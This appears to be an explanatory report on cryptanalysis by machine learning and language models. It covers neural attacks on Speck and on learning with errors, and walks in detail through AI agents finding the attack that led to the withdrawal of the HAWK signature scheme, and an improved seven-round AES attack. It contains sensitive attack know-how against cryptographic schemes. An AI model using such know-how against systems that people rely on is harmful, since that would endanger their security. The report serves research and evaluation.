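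Zheng, Zhang and Wang (2024) wrote that the specific features these neural networks exploit "remain unclear." Shafran, Malach and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Is ML-Based Cryptanalysis Inherently Limited?* that it was somewhat unclear how far machine learning could outperform classical methods.

Gohr also attacked 12 rounds, and other researchers later improved that attack and extended it to 13. The 13-round attack has a time complexity of about 2^51, compared with 2^57 for an older classical attack, and much of the gain came from improvements to the classical steps that run before the network. Conventional differential cryptanalysis still attacks more rounds. In their July 2026 benchmark, Fluri and colleagues list a 14-round attack from 2023 as the best on Speck-32/64, with a time complexity of about 2^61, which is only about ten times less work than trying all 2^64 keys.

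### Learning with errors

Researchers have also trained networks to attack learning with errors (LWE), the problem behind Kyber and several other post-quantum schemes. The secret is a list s of n whole numbers. The attacker sees many equations of the form

b = a·s + e (mod q),

where a is a list of known random numbers, e is a small unknown error, and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q. Suppose q is 17, the secret is (3, 5) and a is (2, 7). Then a·s is 2×3 + 7×5 = 41, which leaves a remainder of 7, and an error of 1 turns the published answer into 8.

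Without the errors, anyone could solve n such equations by the elimination method taught in school. But elimination adds equations together, and their errors build up until they hide the answer. Classical attacks instead convert the equations into a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and search it for an unusually short vector that reveals the secret.

In 2022 Emily Wenger and others introduced SALSA, which trains a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict b from a. If its predictions become better than chance, the network has learned information about the secret that the attacker can try to extract. SALSA worked for n up to 128, on secrets made of zeros and at most four ones. This is a very weak version of the problem, because with n = 128 and four ones there are only about 10.7 million possible secrets, and a laptop can try them all.

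The group's 2023 follow-up, PICANTE, improved on this result by recovering secrets with n = 350 and 60 ones, out of roughly 2^227 possibilities. The improvement depended on applying lattice reduction, which classical attacks also use, to the equations before training the network on them.

Kyber's secrets are much denser. In the smallest version, the secret has 512 entries, of which about 350 are nonzero on average. In 2024 Wenger and others tested several attacks at Kyber's dimensions, but with only 9 to 11 nonzero entries in the secret. SALSA succeeded in a little over a day, while a standard lattice attack found nothing in more than 1,100 hours. However, the Cool and Cruel attack did about as well as SALSA without training a network, so the sparse secrets seem to explain more of the success than the machine learning does. The results are a reason for caution about sparse secrets, which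 some systems for computing on encrypted data use to save time, but they are little evidence against Kyber.

Neither line of work seems to have had a recent breakthrough comparable to the SHA-2 results. The examples of machine-learning cryptanalysis Saarinen gave in August 2026 were still from 2019 and 2022, and his own new results came from working with language models.

### Effects on new schemes

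None of these attacks broke a full-strength scheme, and most of their targets were already old. SHA-1 had been public for 11 years when De Cannière and Rechberger automated the trail search, and Speck had been public for six when researchers first attacked it with a neural network. Solvers have also helped researchers attack newer designs. In 2025, they used one to find the first practical collision in Xoodyak, a finalist in NIST's lightweight competition, but only after cutting its core from 12 rounds to two.

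Trained networks have particular trouble with full-strength ciphers because they need a detectable pattern to learn from, and in Speck that pattern has almost disappeared after eight rounds. The method is therefore more likely to succeed on small ciphers and sparse secrets, and success there is weak evidence that it would work on anything larger.

Solvers probably had more influence on new schemes, though mostly before publication. Benamira and colleagues note that automated tools partly made up for the shortage of cryptanalysts and improved the designs. A designer who can rule out good trails in an afternoon will fix a weak cipher before publishing it, so the weak version never appears in a list of broken schemes. If this happened often, solvers may have lengthened the average time between proposal and break, because fewer weak ciphers were published.

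This protection covers only weaknesses that someone has already encoded in a form the solver can search. Differential trails are well suited to such encoding, but the attack that broke SIKE used a link to Kani's theorem that nobody had thought to search for.

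## HAWK: from third-round candidate to withdrawal

A language model, unlike a solver, can read the papers about a scheme and look for ways to combine their ideas. The attack on the signature scheme HAWK is one of the clearest examples. Four cryptographers published HAWK in December 2022, and NIST advanced it to the third round of its competition for additional signature schemes in May 2026. The designers withdrew it on 29 July, a day after Anthropic released an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found.

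### A square grid in disguise

HAWK is a lattice scheme, like Kyber. A lattice is a grid of points described by a basis, which is a set of steps that together reach every point. The same lattice has many bases. Finding the grid point nearest to a given location is easy when the steps are short and at right angles, but very hard in high dimensions when they are long and nearly parallel.

Most lattice schemes use lattices that look random. HAWK's designers started from the simplest lattice, the grid of all points with whole-number coordinates, and disguised it. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* that they wanted to explore "a completely new direction" for lattices. Recovering the key means undoing the disguise, which is a case of the lattice isomorphism problem, the problem of finding the rotation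 that turns one lattice into another of the same shape.

In two dimensions an attacker can do this by hand. The steps (2, 1) and (1, 1) together reach every point of the ordinary square grid. Their squared lengths are 5 and 2, and their dot product is 2×1 + 1×1 = 3. If the public key consists only of 5, 2 and 3, an attacker can calculate that the first step minus the second has a squared length of 5 − 2×3 + 2 = 1, so it must be one of the grid's short steps. Another combination gives the other short step, which completes the attack.

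A real HAWK public key is a much larger table of the same kind, and any basis that produces the table works as a secret key. The smallest version the designers proposed for use has 1,024 dimensions, and finding the right combinations in that many requires an enormous search.

To sign a message, the key's owner turns the message's digest into a target and uses the secret basis to find a lattice point near that target. Other people can use the public table to check that the point is near enough, but the table doesn't help them find such a point.

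A full table for 1,024 dimensions would have over a million entries. The designers made it far smaller by adding algebraic structure. They grouped the coordinates into blocks of n numbers and treated each block as the coefficients of a polynomial in a symbol ζ, where ζ^n = −1. They proposed two sizes for use, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, named for their values of n, and published a smaller one, HAWK-256, as a challenge for cryptanalysts.

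The resulting scheme was compact, with a public key of 1,024 bytes and a signature of 555 bytes, according to slides by Pulles, another of the designers. Signing and checking are fast and need only whole-number arithmetic, which NIST gave as one of its reasons for keeping HAWK in the competition. Saarinen says many people saw HAWK as a successor to Falcon, a lattice signature scheme that NIST is standardising.

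### Early signs of trouble

The structure that makes HAWK's keys small can also help an attacker. In 2024 Hengyi Luo and colleagues found a lattice symmetry that solved omSVP, the problem on which HAWK's designers had based their proof against forgery. The designers then redefined the problem so that this symmetry no longer counted as a solution.

Van Gent and HAWK co-designer Pulles (2025) then proved, in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key*, that an attacker who knew one more symmetry, beyond the obvious ones, could reduce key recovery to a problem in a lattice of at most half the dimension. This would halve HAWK's bits of security. But nobody knew of such a symmetry, so the result did not yet affect HAWK.

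A 2024 attack by other cryptanalysts ran in polynomial time on versions of the problem that use different number systems from HAWK's. *Cryptanalysis of rank-2 module-LIP* (Allombert, Pellet-Mary and van Woerden, 2025) extended the attack to more of these versions. Roughly, the extended attack works if the equation that defines ζ has at least one real solution. HAWK's equation, ζ^n = −1 with n even, has none, so the attack does not apply to HAWK.

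On 14 May 2026, NIST announced in *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* that it had kept HAWK after 18 months of evaluation. HAWK was the only lattice scheme left. NIST also asked cryptanalysts to study its assumptions further, particularly the lattice isomorphism problem in the number system HAWK uses. In the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*, John Preuß Mattsson quoted NIST's view that a better understanding of these fairly new assumptions would be "a primary challenge" for HAWK.

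### The Guessing Game

HAWK's designers stated that the scheme had certain properties beyond resistance to forgery. This smaller claim was the first to be refuted, by Dao (2026) in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*. Some of those properties have to hold even if an attacker registers a public key of their own choosing, but HAWK's reference software barely checked whether a key was valid.

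On 25 June, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) described a much more serious attack in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, an algorithm that they thought would recover a HAWK key in polynomial time. If they were right, no practical key size would be safe. People call the attack by the paper's subtitle, "a Guessing Game".

The algorithm randomly scrambles the public key without changing the underlying secret. Each scrambled version leads to a problem in another area of algebra, and a small share of these problems are unusually easy. The algorithm repeats the scrambling until it finds an easy problem, then solves it and uses the solution to recover the secret. Each attempt takes polynomial time, so the whole attack does too if the number of attempts grows at most polynomially in n.

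Nelson and colleagues supported that last condition with four unproven assumptions. They called the assumptions very plausible but said they had not tested them, and they did not claim that HAWK was broken.

Saarinen tried to test the attack by building it with two language models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. He had the models extract a step-by-step description from the paper, implement it in small pieces, and check each piece, including against a toy version of HAWK. This took perhaps a few hundred prompts over 48 hours. For three other cryptographic implementations that year, he estimated the work would have taken five times as long without AI.

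| n | Attempts | Successes | Typical number of ideal classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,467 | 17 (0.7%) | 242 |
| 16 | 51 | 0 | 87,330 |

The zero in the second row is weak evidence by itself, because 51 attempts would all fail about 70% of the time even if an attempt were as likely to succeed at n = 16 as at n = 8. The last column matters more, as it gives the number of classes in the number systems that arise in the attack, and the more classes there are, the rarer the easy problems should be. Nelson and colleagues expected the number of attempts to grow roughly as n³, or eightfold with each doubling of n. The number of classes grew about 360-fold between n = 8 and n = 16, and reaching HAWK-512, where n = 512, takes five more doublings.

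The error was in the fourth assumption. When estimating how often an easy problem would turn up, the team had left a large group of objects, called fractional ideals, out of a count. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged the mistake on 30 June, after discussions with Saarinen and the cryptographer Daniel Apon, and said that the algorithm appeared to take more than polynomial time. They added that experiments had confirmed the other three assumptions. On 5 July, Saarinen (2026) published his analysis, *HAWK “Guessing Game” is not Polynomial-Time*, with all the code and data.

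The claimed attack's main conclusion was retracted after five days. In this case, AI models helped to clear HAWK by making it easy to run an attack that had been described but never run, though people still had to decide what to measure and work out why the numbers were wrong.

### Two attacks from language models

By then HAWK's designers knew of a different attack. Anthropic had privately sent them its result in June, but nobody else in the public discussion saw it until 28 July.

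Luo, whose team had found the 2024 symmetry, was meanwhile working on HAWK with GPT-5.6. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), an article on PostQuantum.com, reports that an anonymous draft of the resulting attack, dated 17 July, reduced key recovery to finding a fairly short vector in a lattice of dimension 3n/4 + 1, which is 385 for HAWK-512. After Anthropic's announcement, Luo posted the attack on NIST's forum and said that GPT-5.6 had produced it with minimal human guidance. It is weaker than Anthropic's and uses a different mechanism.

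Two models from competing companies had therefore produced attacks on the same scheme within weeks of each other, which makes it less likely that Anthropic's result was a fluke. This is weaker evidence of what a model can do for a beginner, because Luo already knew HAWK's weak points well and could recognise a promising answer.

### A hidden symmetry

*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (2026), by two Anthropic researchers, Straznickas and Weis, presents the stronger attack. SVP, the shortest vector problem, is the task of finding the shortest vector between two distinct points of a lattice. The best known methods take exponentially longer as the dimension grows, so working in fewer dimensions makes an attack much faster.

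A symmetry of a lattice is a rotation or reflection that maps the lattice onto itself. For example, reflecting a square grid across its diagonal maps every grid point to a grid point. The points on the diagonal stay in place and form a one-dimensional lattice. Van Gent and Pulles had shown that, for HAWK, the points a suitable symmetry leaves in place similarly form a lattice of half the dimension, and that its short vectors reveal the key.

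HAWK's lattice is a disguised square grid, so it has a huge number of symmetries. An attacker normally can't see them without removing the disguise. The polynomial structure makes a few visible, but those don't help the attacker.

The new attack starts with an operation on polynomials that replaces ζ with −ζ, flipping the sign of every odd-numbered coefficient. Applying it to the secret basis gives a second basis, and the relation between the two provides the kind of symmetry van Gent and Pulles needed. As far as Straznickas and Weis know, every earlier attack of this type had used only one such operation, complex conjugation, which swaps ζ with 1/ζ. In its May report, NIST had noted that the earlier techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to HAWK's number system.

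The relation depends on the secret key, so the attacker can't calculate it directly. But it satisfies equations that anyone can write down from the public key. The solutions to those equations form a new lattice with n dimensions. The relation is one of the shortest vectors in this lattice, so the attacker can find the symmetry by solving another short-vector problem.

A search in n dimensions would be no improvement, since n is 512 for HAWK-512 and the designers already estimated that an attacker would need to search in only 452. But the new lattice is almost a square grid in disguise. About half of its perpendicular steps have one length, and the rest are longer by a factor of √2. In 2023, Ducas had published an algorithm that uncovers a disguised square grid by searching in only about half its dimensions. His proof doesn't cover a grid with two step lengths, so Straznickas and Weis adapted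 a later proof. The largest search then has dimension n/2 + 1, or 257 for HAWK-512.

### What the attack costs

The table gives the estimated work before and after the attack, in elementary logic gates, from Straznickas and Weis's paper.

| Version | Search dimension | Gates per search | Total gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (challenge) | 211 → 129 | 2^74 → 2^52 | – |
| HAWK-512 | 452 → 257 | 2^141 → 2^86 | 2^150 → 2^108 |
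| HAWK-1024 | 940 → 513 | 2^278 → 2^158 | 2^288 → 2^182 |

The exponent for a full attack on HAWK-512 falls by less than half partly because the two totals include different numbers of searches. The designers allowed for only 512, while the proof behind the new attack allows for up to about 2^22, probably far more than an attacker would need. Using the designers' less formal method, Straznickas and Weis get about 2^81 gates for HAWK-512 and 2^147 for HAWK-1024. Neither method counts the work of moving data in and out of memory.

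HAWK-512 now falls far short of NIST's 2^143-gate target on either estimate. HAWK is broken by the definition Bernstein used for the earlier post-quantum candidates, but the attack is not practical at the key sizes the designers proposed. Straznickas and Weis did not attempt HAWK-512, and Anthropic describes the larger keys as impractical to attack. The attack still takes exponential time, so longer keys would restore the lost security, unlike with SIKE.

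Straznickas and Weis ran the attack on HAWK-256 and recovered working keys for two public keys. Every attempt succeeded. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected time as three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. The program finishes by signing a message with the recovered key and checking the signature with HAWK's reference software.

The drop from 2^64 to 2^38 that Anthropic announced for HAWK-256 isn't comparable with the gate totals for the larger keys. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* points out that these two figures don't appear together in the paper, where the closest equivalent is a drop from 2^62 to 2^38 for a single search under a simplified formula.

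The attack doesn't carry over to Falcon, which rests on a different problem. *Beyond LWE* (2026), a survey of post-quantum assumptions, points out that the attack targets the algebraic structure HAWK adds to its lattice, rather than the lattice isomorphism problem in general. The attack doesn't work in some other number systems, but Straznickas and Weis estimate that a related, weaker attack would still apply there, with a search dimension about 28% below the designers' figure.

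### How the model found it

One Anthropic researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, ran the project over about a week. The researcher set up several Mythos agents in an isolated computing environment with mathematical software and published papers, and mostly left them to work. According to Anthropic, the human advice concerned project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking results.

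The agents began with a long review of the literature, then moved between mathematical reasoning and small experiments. Two of them looked into what became the key idea. One rejected it as infeasible, but the other kept going and found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that they had an effective attack. A single agent might well have stopped at the rejection. Running several costs more, but it allows one agent to pursue an idea that another gave up on too soon.

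Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use. That is cheap compared with years of specialists' time, but Anthropic doesn't say how many similar projects found nothing, so the average cost of a result like this could be much higher.

Outsiders could check the attack but not how it was discovered, because Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public. The paper's account of the discovery is consistent, however. Straznickas and Weis write that most of the paper's mathematical discoveries were "AI-assisted" and that they mainly directed, organised and verified the work. A person also decided to spend $100,000 on HAWK rather than on another scheme.

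### Withdrawal

Anthropic published the attack on 28 July and announced it on NIST's forum the same day. Apon replied within about five hours that he had checked the result independently. The HAWK team withdrew the scheme roughly 17 hours after the announcement, by the count of the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), a security vendor. The designers had received the attack in June and helped to verify it, so they had at least four weeks to consider what to do before it was published.

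The team confirmed that the attack roughly halves the dimension in which an attacker has to search. They concluded that any of the obvious repairs, such as doubling the parameters or adding more blocks to the lattice, would make HAWK uncompetitive. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* now lists the scheme as withdrawn by its submitters.

HAWK-1024 still exceeds the 2^143 target for the lowest security level, even on the less formal estimate, so users could in principle have switched to it. But someone on the forum had already pointed out that its key and signature together are about as large as those of ML-DSA-44, which NIST has standardised. At that size, there was little reason to choose a newer scheme with a less familiar security assumption. HAWK's main selling point was its efficiency, so the attack was enough to end its candidacy even though nobody can run it against the proposed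 keys.

Ducas does not consider HAWK completely broken, since people could still use it securely at larger sizes. He says the designers deliberately pushed for maximum efficiency, and that "we went one step too far" compared with the standardised methods. He plans to keep working on the underlying idea without the pressure of a competition.

### Adaptation or discovery?

The people closest to HAWK describe the model's contribution as the last step of a longer effort. Van Gent thinks only one modest step was missing from his work with Pulles. Ducas says three or four earlier attacks had come very close. One of these may have been a method that Cong Ling's group presented at the 2026 Eurocrypt conference, which also reduced the dimension of the problem. Saarinen writes that most of the ingredients were well known to the HAWK team. The team had produced some of them itself, including Ducas's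 algorithm for disguised grids and the result on symmetries that Pulles co-wrote.

Matthew Green makes the same point on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. He thinks the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics and comes from applying known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. He finds this worrying because AI systems do this kind of work well.

The model arguably deserves more credit. Van Gent and Pulles had said exactly what an attacker would need, and NIST had asked for more work in the same area, but the specialists who knew the ingredients best had about a year to combine them and did not. A missing step often looks small once someone has found it, and at least one of the Mythos agents thought the idea would fail. Besides choosing a new operation on ζ, the attack required realising that the symmetry would appear as a short vector in a lattice that anyone can compute,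 and then proving that Ducas's approach still worked on that lattice.

On balance, "adaptation" seems the better word, though experts had missed this one. Ducas argues that finding the right direction is harder than taking the final step, and here people had found the direction. The attack on SIKE, by comparison, used a theorem from outside the literature on the scheme. Most human cryptanalysis is also adaptation, so a model that could do only this would still speed up much of the field.

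It can be hard to tell how much of an AI-assisted result is new. Straznickas and Weis thank the HAWK team for helping them credit earlier work properly, and say that AI assistance makes this harder. A model's output may include an idea without a clear source, and an operator from another field may not recognise it.

### How much time the model saved

HAWK's designers learned of the attack three and a half years after they had published the scheme. The model's work took 60 hours, but its agents started with papers that did not exist in 2022. Ducas's algorithm dates from 2023, the proof that Straznickas and Weis adapted is from 2024, and van Gent and Pulles's result is from 2025. If the model needed all three results, it could have found the attack only about a year earlier than it did.

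The model may have saved much less time. Leiden University reports that a person reached similar results later in the week that Anthropic published its attack. The model was a month or two ahead of human cryptanalysts if that person worked independently, and possibly further ahead if the published attack helped. NIST's request in May would probably have drawn more people to the problem in any case.

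The larger saving would require a model to come up with the ingredients as well as combine them. Researchers could test this by giving a model only what cryptographers knew in December 2022 and asking it to attack HAWK. Mythos Preview is poorly suited to this test because it was probably trained on the later papers. A success would still not mean that anyone could have broken HAWK sooner, since Anthropic says that language models could not break even the most basic ciphers a year before this attack.

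An attacker with $100,000 can now set a model to work on a scheme the day it is published, and again whenever a relevant paper appears. For HAWK, this would have removed most of the year between van Gent and Pulles's paper and the attack, but not the two and a half years of human work that led to the paper.

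## AES reduced to seven rounds

On the day it released the HAWK attack, Anthropic also published a faster attack on a seven-round version of AES-128, which uses a 128-bit key and normally has ten rounds. Claude Mythos Preview found both attacks. *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, by Nasr and Carlini, describes how the AES attack works and how they checked it.

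AES is a harder target than HAWK because cryptanalysts have had much longer to study it. The best known attack on all ten rounds is only about four times faster than trying every key.

AES arranges its 128-bit block as a four-by-four square of bytes. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed lookup table (the S-box), shifts the rows of the square, mixes the four bytes in each column, and then XORs in key material. The attacks below are chosen-plaintext attacks, in which the attacker can obtain encryptions of any blocks under one unknown key and wants to find that key.

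### Trading storage for time

In a meet-in-the-middle attack, the attacker partly encrypts a known plaintext, partly decrypts its ciphertext, and looks for keys that make the two results agree. Suppose a cipher encrypts each block twice, with two separate 56-bit keys. Trying every pair of keys takes 2^112 attempts. But an attacker who knows one plaintext and its ciphertext can encrypt the plaintext under every possible first key and store the 2^56 results. The attacker then decrypts the ciphertext under every possible second key and checks each result against the stored ones. This takes about 2^57 steps and a very large table.

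Demirci and Selçuk adapted the idea to AES in 2008. Their attack takes 256 inputs that differ only in the first byte, runs them through four rounds, and records the first byte of each output. There are 2^2048 possible lists of 256 bytes, but 25 bytes of the cipher's internal state determine the result, so at most 2^200 lists can occur. The attacker stores all of these in advance, guesses the few key bytes needed to undo the rounds on either side of the four-round core, and checks whether the resulting list is in the table. It always is if the guess is correct, and almost never is otherwise.

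A table of 2^200 entries is too large to be useful against a 128-bit key. In 2010 Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir reduced the table to 2^127 entries. They also avoided guessing one of the bytes, which affects only the order of the list, by recording how often each value appeared and ignoring the order. The resulting attack on seven-round AES-128 took about 2^116 steps, fewer than trying every key.

In *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting*, Derbez, Fouque and Jean (2013) brought the data, time and memory needed to attack seven-round AES all below 2^100. In *Exhausting Demirci-Selçuk Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks against Reduced-Round AES*, Derbez and Fouque (2015) automated an exhaustive search of this family of attacks. Their program rediscovered the 2013 attacks but did not reduce the 2^99 running time of the version that Mythos later improved.

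| Attack on seven rounds | Chosen plaintexts | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2^116 | 2^116 | 2^116 |
| 2013, balanced | 2^97 | 2^99 | 2^98 |
| 2013, less memory | 2^105 | 2^99 | 2^90 |
| 2026, same data | 2^105 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 | about 2^89 |
| 2026, balanced | 2^96.1 | 2^96.3 | 2^96.1 |

### The Möbius Bridge

The 2013 attack involves nine key bytes. For each pair of messages the attacker tests, constraints leave about 2^16 possibilities for eight of these bytes. The attacker has to try all 256 values of the ninth. Unlike the byte eliminated in 2010, the ninth byte changes the values in the list, because an S-box lies between it and the part of the cipher that the table describes.

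The model got around this by using the S-box's formula. The S-box treats a byte as an element of a 256-element number system, takes its reciprocal, applies a fixed linear map and adds a constant. The AES designers chose this formula because it provably resists differential cryptanalysis and makes a hidden weakness unlikely.

Suppose two inputs to the S-box are a and a + d, where + means XOR. The table can supply the difference d. From the ciphertexts, the attacker can work out the two S-box outputs, except that the same unknown key byte has been added to both. Adding the two values together cancels that byte and the constant. Undoing the linear map then leaves 1/a + 1/(a + d). Since a + a = 0 in this number system, the sum simplifies to d/(a(a + d)), and its reciprocal is

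g = a²·(1/d) + a.

The attacker can calculate g from the ciphertexts and 1/d from the table. They don't know a, but it is the same for the whole list. The two lists therefore differ only by an unknown multiplier and an unknown shift, each the same for every value.

The same method works with ordinary numbers. If the table contains 1, 2 and 5, and the unknown operation multiplies by 3 and adds 4, the attacker sees 7, 10 and 19. The gaps are 1 and 3 in the first list and 3 and 9 in the second. In both, the second gap is three times the first, so this ratio identifies the list without revealing the multiplier or the number added.

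The model used this principle to build a fingerprint that also does not depend on the order of the list. The attacker can look it up without guessing the ninth byte, then recover that byte with little computation after a match. The model's name for the method, Möbius Bridge, comes from the formula linking g and d, which is a Möbius transformation.

This reduces the number of guesses from 2^96 to 2^88, but each guess takes more work. The first version of the fingerprint needed about 2^19 table lookups per guess, compared with 1,280 in the 2013 attack, which would have made the new attack slightly slower. The model then found ways to reuse calculations from one guess to the next, and a second fingerprint that needed less computation. Depending on how many of these improvements one counts, a guess now takes between about 390 and 1,690 lookups, and the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster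 than the 2013 attack.

Nasr and Carlini timed the main steps of the new attack and the 2013 attack on the same machine. From these timings they calculated that the new attack is about 360 times faster than the 2013 attack as published, but only about 115 times faster if the 2013 attack also uses the optimisations that apply to it.

### Why full AES is still safe

The attack still needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts, all encrypted under one key. Transmitting this much data at a terabyte per second would take roughly 20 trillion years, according to *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026). The security engineer Jon Callas likewise writes in *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the attack is "not going to happen in our space-time continuum."

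Cryptanalysts often judge an attack by the largest of its data, time and memory requirements. By that measure the main version is no improvement, because its largest requirement is still 2^105. The balanced version is a fairer comparison, and its largest requirement fell from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a factor of about 6.5. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* therefore treats the result as a gain of 2.7 bits and points out that "200 to 800 times" describes only the running time.

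The full cipher also has three more rounds, and there is no obvious way to extend the new method to them. Nasr and Carlini explain that the method can't eliminate a second key byte, because every other unknown byte passes through the column-mixing step, which destroys the simple relation between the two lists. Practical attacks cover several fewer rounds. *Polytopic Sieving* (Kölbl, September 2026) reduced the data needed for a practical attack on four rounds.

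### How much the prompts contributed

An Anthropic researcher built a scaffold, a program that let the model propose ideas, test them experimentally, and keep working for days. The first runs produced no results. The model reported that AES was the most-studied block cipher and that there was "nothing easy to find."

The researcher replied that models tend to treat the problem as impossible and not try, so they need a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote the scaffold with instructions to search for new ideas. It found some that would help against six rounds, and the researcher asked why it wasn't attacking seven.

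Over the next three days the model produced several hundred million tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. The researcher sent only three substantive messages in that time, telling the model to look for new attacks, to stop trying to switch to another cipher, and to ignore "low hanging fruit." None contained any cryptography. The model found the Möbius Bridge three days later and spent a few more days refining the attack. By then it had produced about a billion tokens, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

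Anthropic (2026) also released a record of the session in which the main idea appeared, rewritten by the model to summarise its programs and their output. The model's instructions were to act as an "inventor" and find a new family of attacks on six-round AES, on the level of differential cryptanalysis. The model reviewed what earlier agents had tried, then proposed and rejected several transformations before finding one that worked. The result was much more modest, an improvement to an existing attack on seven rounds.

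The model's early pessimism was reasonable, given how long people had studied AES, but the project would have ended if the researcher had accepted it. A model's failure to find an attack is therefore hard to interpret. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, suggests that the most significant finding may be that Mythos found nothing stronger against AES. That failure is some evidence that no stronger attack exists, since it came after a billion tokens of work. But the evidence is only modest, because a few sentences of encouragement had already turned one failure into a publishable result.

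### Checking an attack that nobody can run

Unlike the HAWK attack, this one needs far too many steps to run, so readers have to trust the analysis. Matthew Green describes it on Cryptography Engineering as an on-paper result that may or may not give a real speed-up once someone works out all the details. Nasr and Carlini's timings partly address his doubt, but they cover only individual steps, and no machine could hold the full table.

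Nasr and Carlini spent several hundred hours over nearly a month checking the attack and writing the paper, partly because they first had to learn the cryptography. The model had produced the core idea in tens of hours.

They had to establish two things. The first, that a correct guess always produces a matching fingerprint, follows from the algebra and is fairly easy to check. The second, that wrong guesses almost never match, is harder. They tested the attack in several ways:

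- They fixed one key and tried all 4.3 billion values of four of the guessed key bytes. Only the correct value matched the right table entry.
- They ran the complete attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key and recovered all eight keys they tried. Trying every key would have been much faster, so this tested only whether the parts of the attack work together.
- On full-size seven-round AES-128, they recovered 50 out of 50 keys, but helped the attack in two places. They supplied the one table entry that should match, and they used the key to construct the rare message pair that a real attacker would have to find among 2^105 plaintexts.

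Nasr and Carlini designed these experiments but had a language model carry them out. They released the code, so others can check both the tests and the attack for mistakes.

They also give a proof written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It shows that if the 255 values that go into a fingerprint are uniformly random, the chance that the fingerprint matches one of N stored fingerprints is at most N/2^200. With the attack's numbers, this bound makes accidental matches extremely unlikely.

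However, the theorem covers the full fingerprint, while the attack stores only the first 13 bytes, which match by accident far more often. The theorem also assumes that wrong guesses produce random values, which earlier attacks in this family assume too but nobody has proved. The proof therefore rules out a hidden defect in the fingerprint itself, but the estimated rate of false matches depends on the experiments.

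The paper explains these limits in its detailed section on the proof, but its overview describes the proof as showing that the attack rejects wrong keys. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* instead describes it as a check of the formula linking the two lists. Green warns about this kind of problem. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but an expert often has to decide whether it is the theorem the attack needs. The proof also cannot settle whether the idea is new or whether counting lookups is a fair measure of time.

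Nasr and Carlini would like cryptographers to express their standard attack techniques in a form that computers can check. They estimate that automatic checking would have let them produce the paper about ten times faster. Aumasson agrees that the field needs this, since too many papers invent their own notation for essentially the same thing. On NIST's forum, Saarinen argued that AI-assisted attacks should always come with a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a scaled-down target. The AES paper includes such a demonstration, but its machine-checkable proof covers only one component.

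Daniel Apon, who had checked the HAWK attack, asked for a community standard for judging such claims. He wanted it modelled on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's list of signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong. Such a checklist could help reviewers reject bad papers quickly, but it would be less useful for a paper like this one, where most of the work was gaining confidence in a result that looked right.

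### Specialists found a similar shortcut

Six cryptographers, including five of the six people behind the 2010 and 2013 attacks, commented on an early draft of the AES paper. None of the published assessments by Green, Aumasson and Callas reports an error. Green considers the result a small increment and much less interesting than the HAWK attack. Aumasson thinks it is noteworthy regardless of how it was found, because new results on AES are rare.

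On 29 July, a day after Anthropic's announcement, the IACR's preprint archive received *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, by four specialists in symmetric ciphers (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026). It is the most informative follow-up to the announcement, though it may not have been written in response. Bao, Guo and colleagues also use the reciprocal in the S-box to match the two sides of the 2013 attack more efficiently. They report savings in time and memory in both the table-building and key-guessing phases.

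Both methods probably exploit the fact that Möbius transformations do not change the cross-ratio, a quantity calculated from four values. The specialists' paper also contains two other techniques and new distinguishers for three and four rounds. A team is unlikely to have produced all of that in a day, so Bao and colleagues probably found their shortcut independently.

If so, the model was ahead of human cryptanalysts by weeks or months at most, even though the attack had stood for 13 years. Bao and colleagues call it surprising that nobody had examined this use of the reciprocal before. Derbez and Fouque's exhaustive search had not found it either, presumably because their program did not model this property of the S-box. The model's speed still matters, because a person without a background in cryptanalysis reached much the same result as four specialists with about a week of computing.

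### LEA and Serpent

Anthropic also reported attacks on weakened versions of two other block ciphers, LEA and Serpent. LEA is an international standard for devices with little computing power, and Serpent lost to AES in NIST's competition.

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Earlier data | Earlier time | New data | New time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEA | 13 of 24 | 2^98 plaintext pairs | 2^86 | Under 2^30 plaintexts | Under an hour on a desktop |
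| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | Over 2^70 plaintext pairs | 2^90 decryptions | Practical, no figure given | Practical, no figure given |

The LEA result is a much larger practical advance than the AES result. An attack that nobody could have run before now needs about 17 gigabytes of encrypted data and an ordinary computer. It is also much easier to check, because it can be run from start to finish. The attack does not cover 11 of LEA's rounds, and each further round may be far harder to break, as the jump in difficulty between six and seven rounds of AES shows. Anthropic was still studying how the attack extends to 14 rounds and why some keys are harder to recover than others.

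Serpent has even more room to spare, since six rounds is only half of the 12 that Bernstein estimated it needs.

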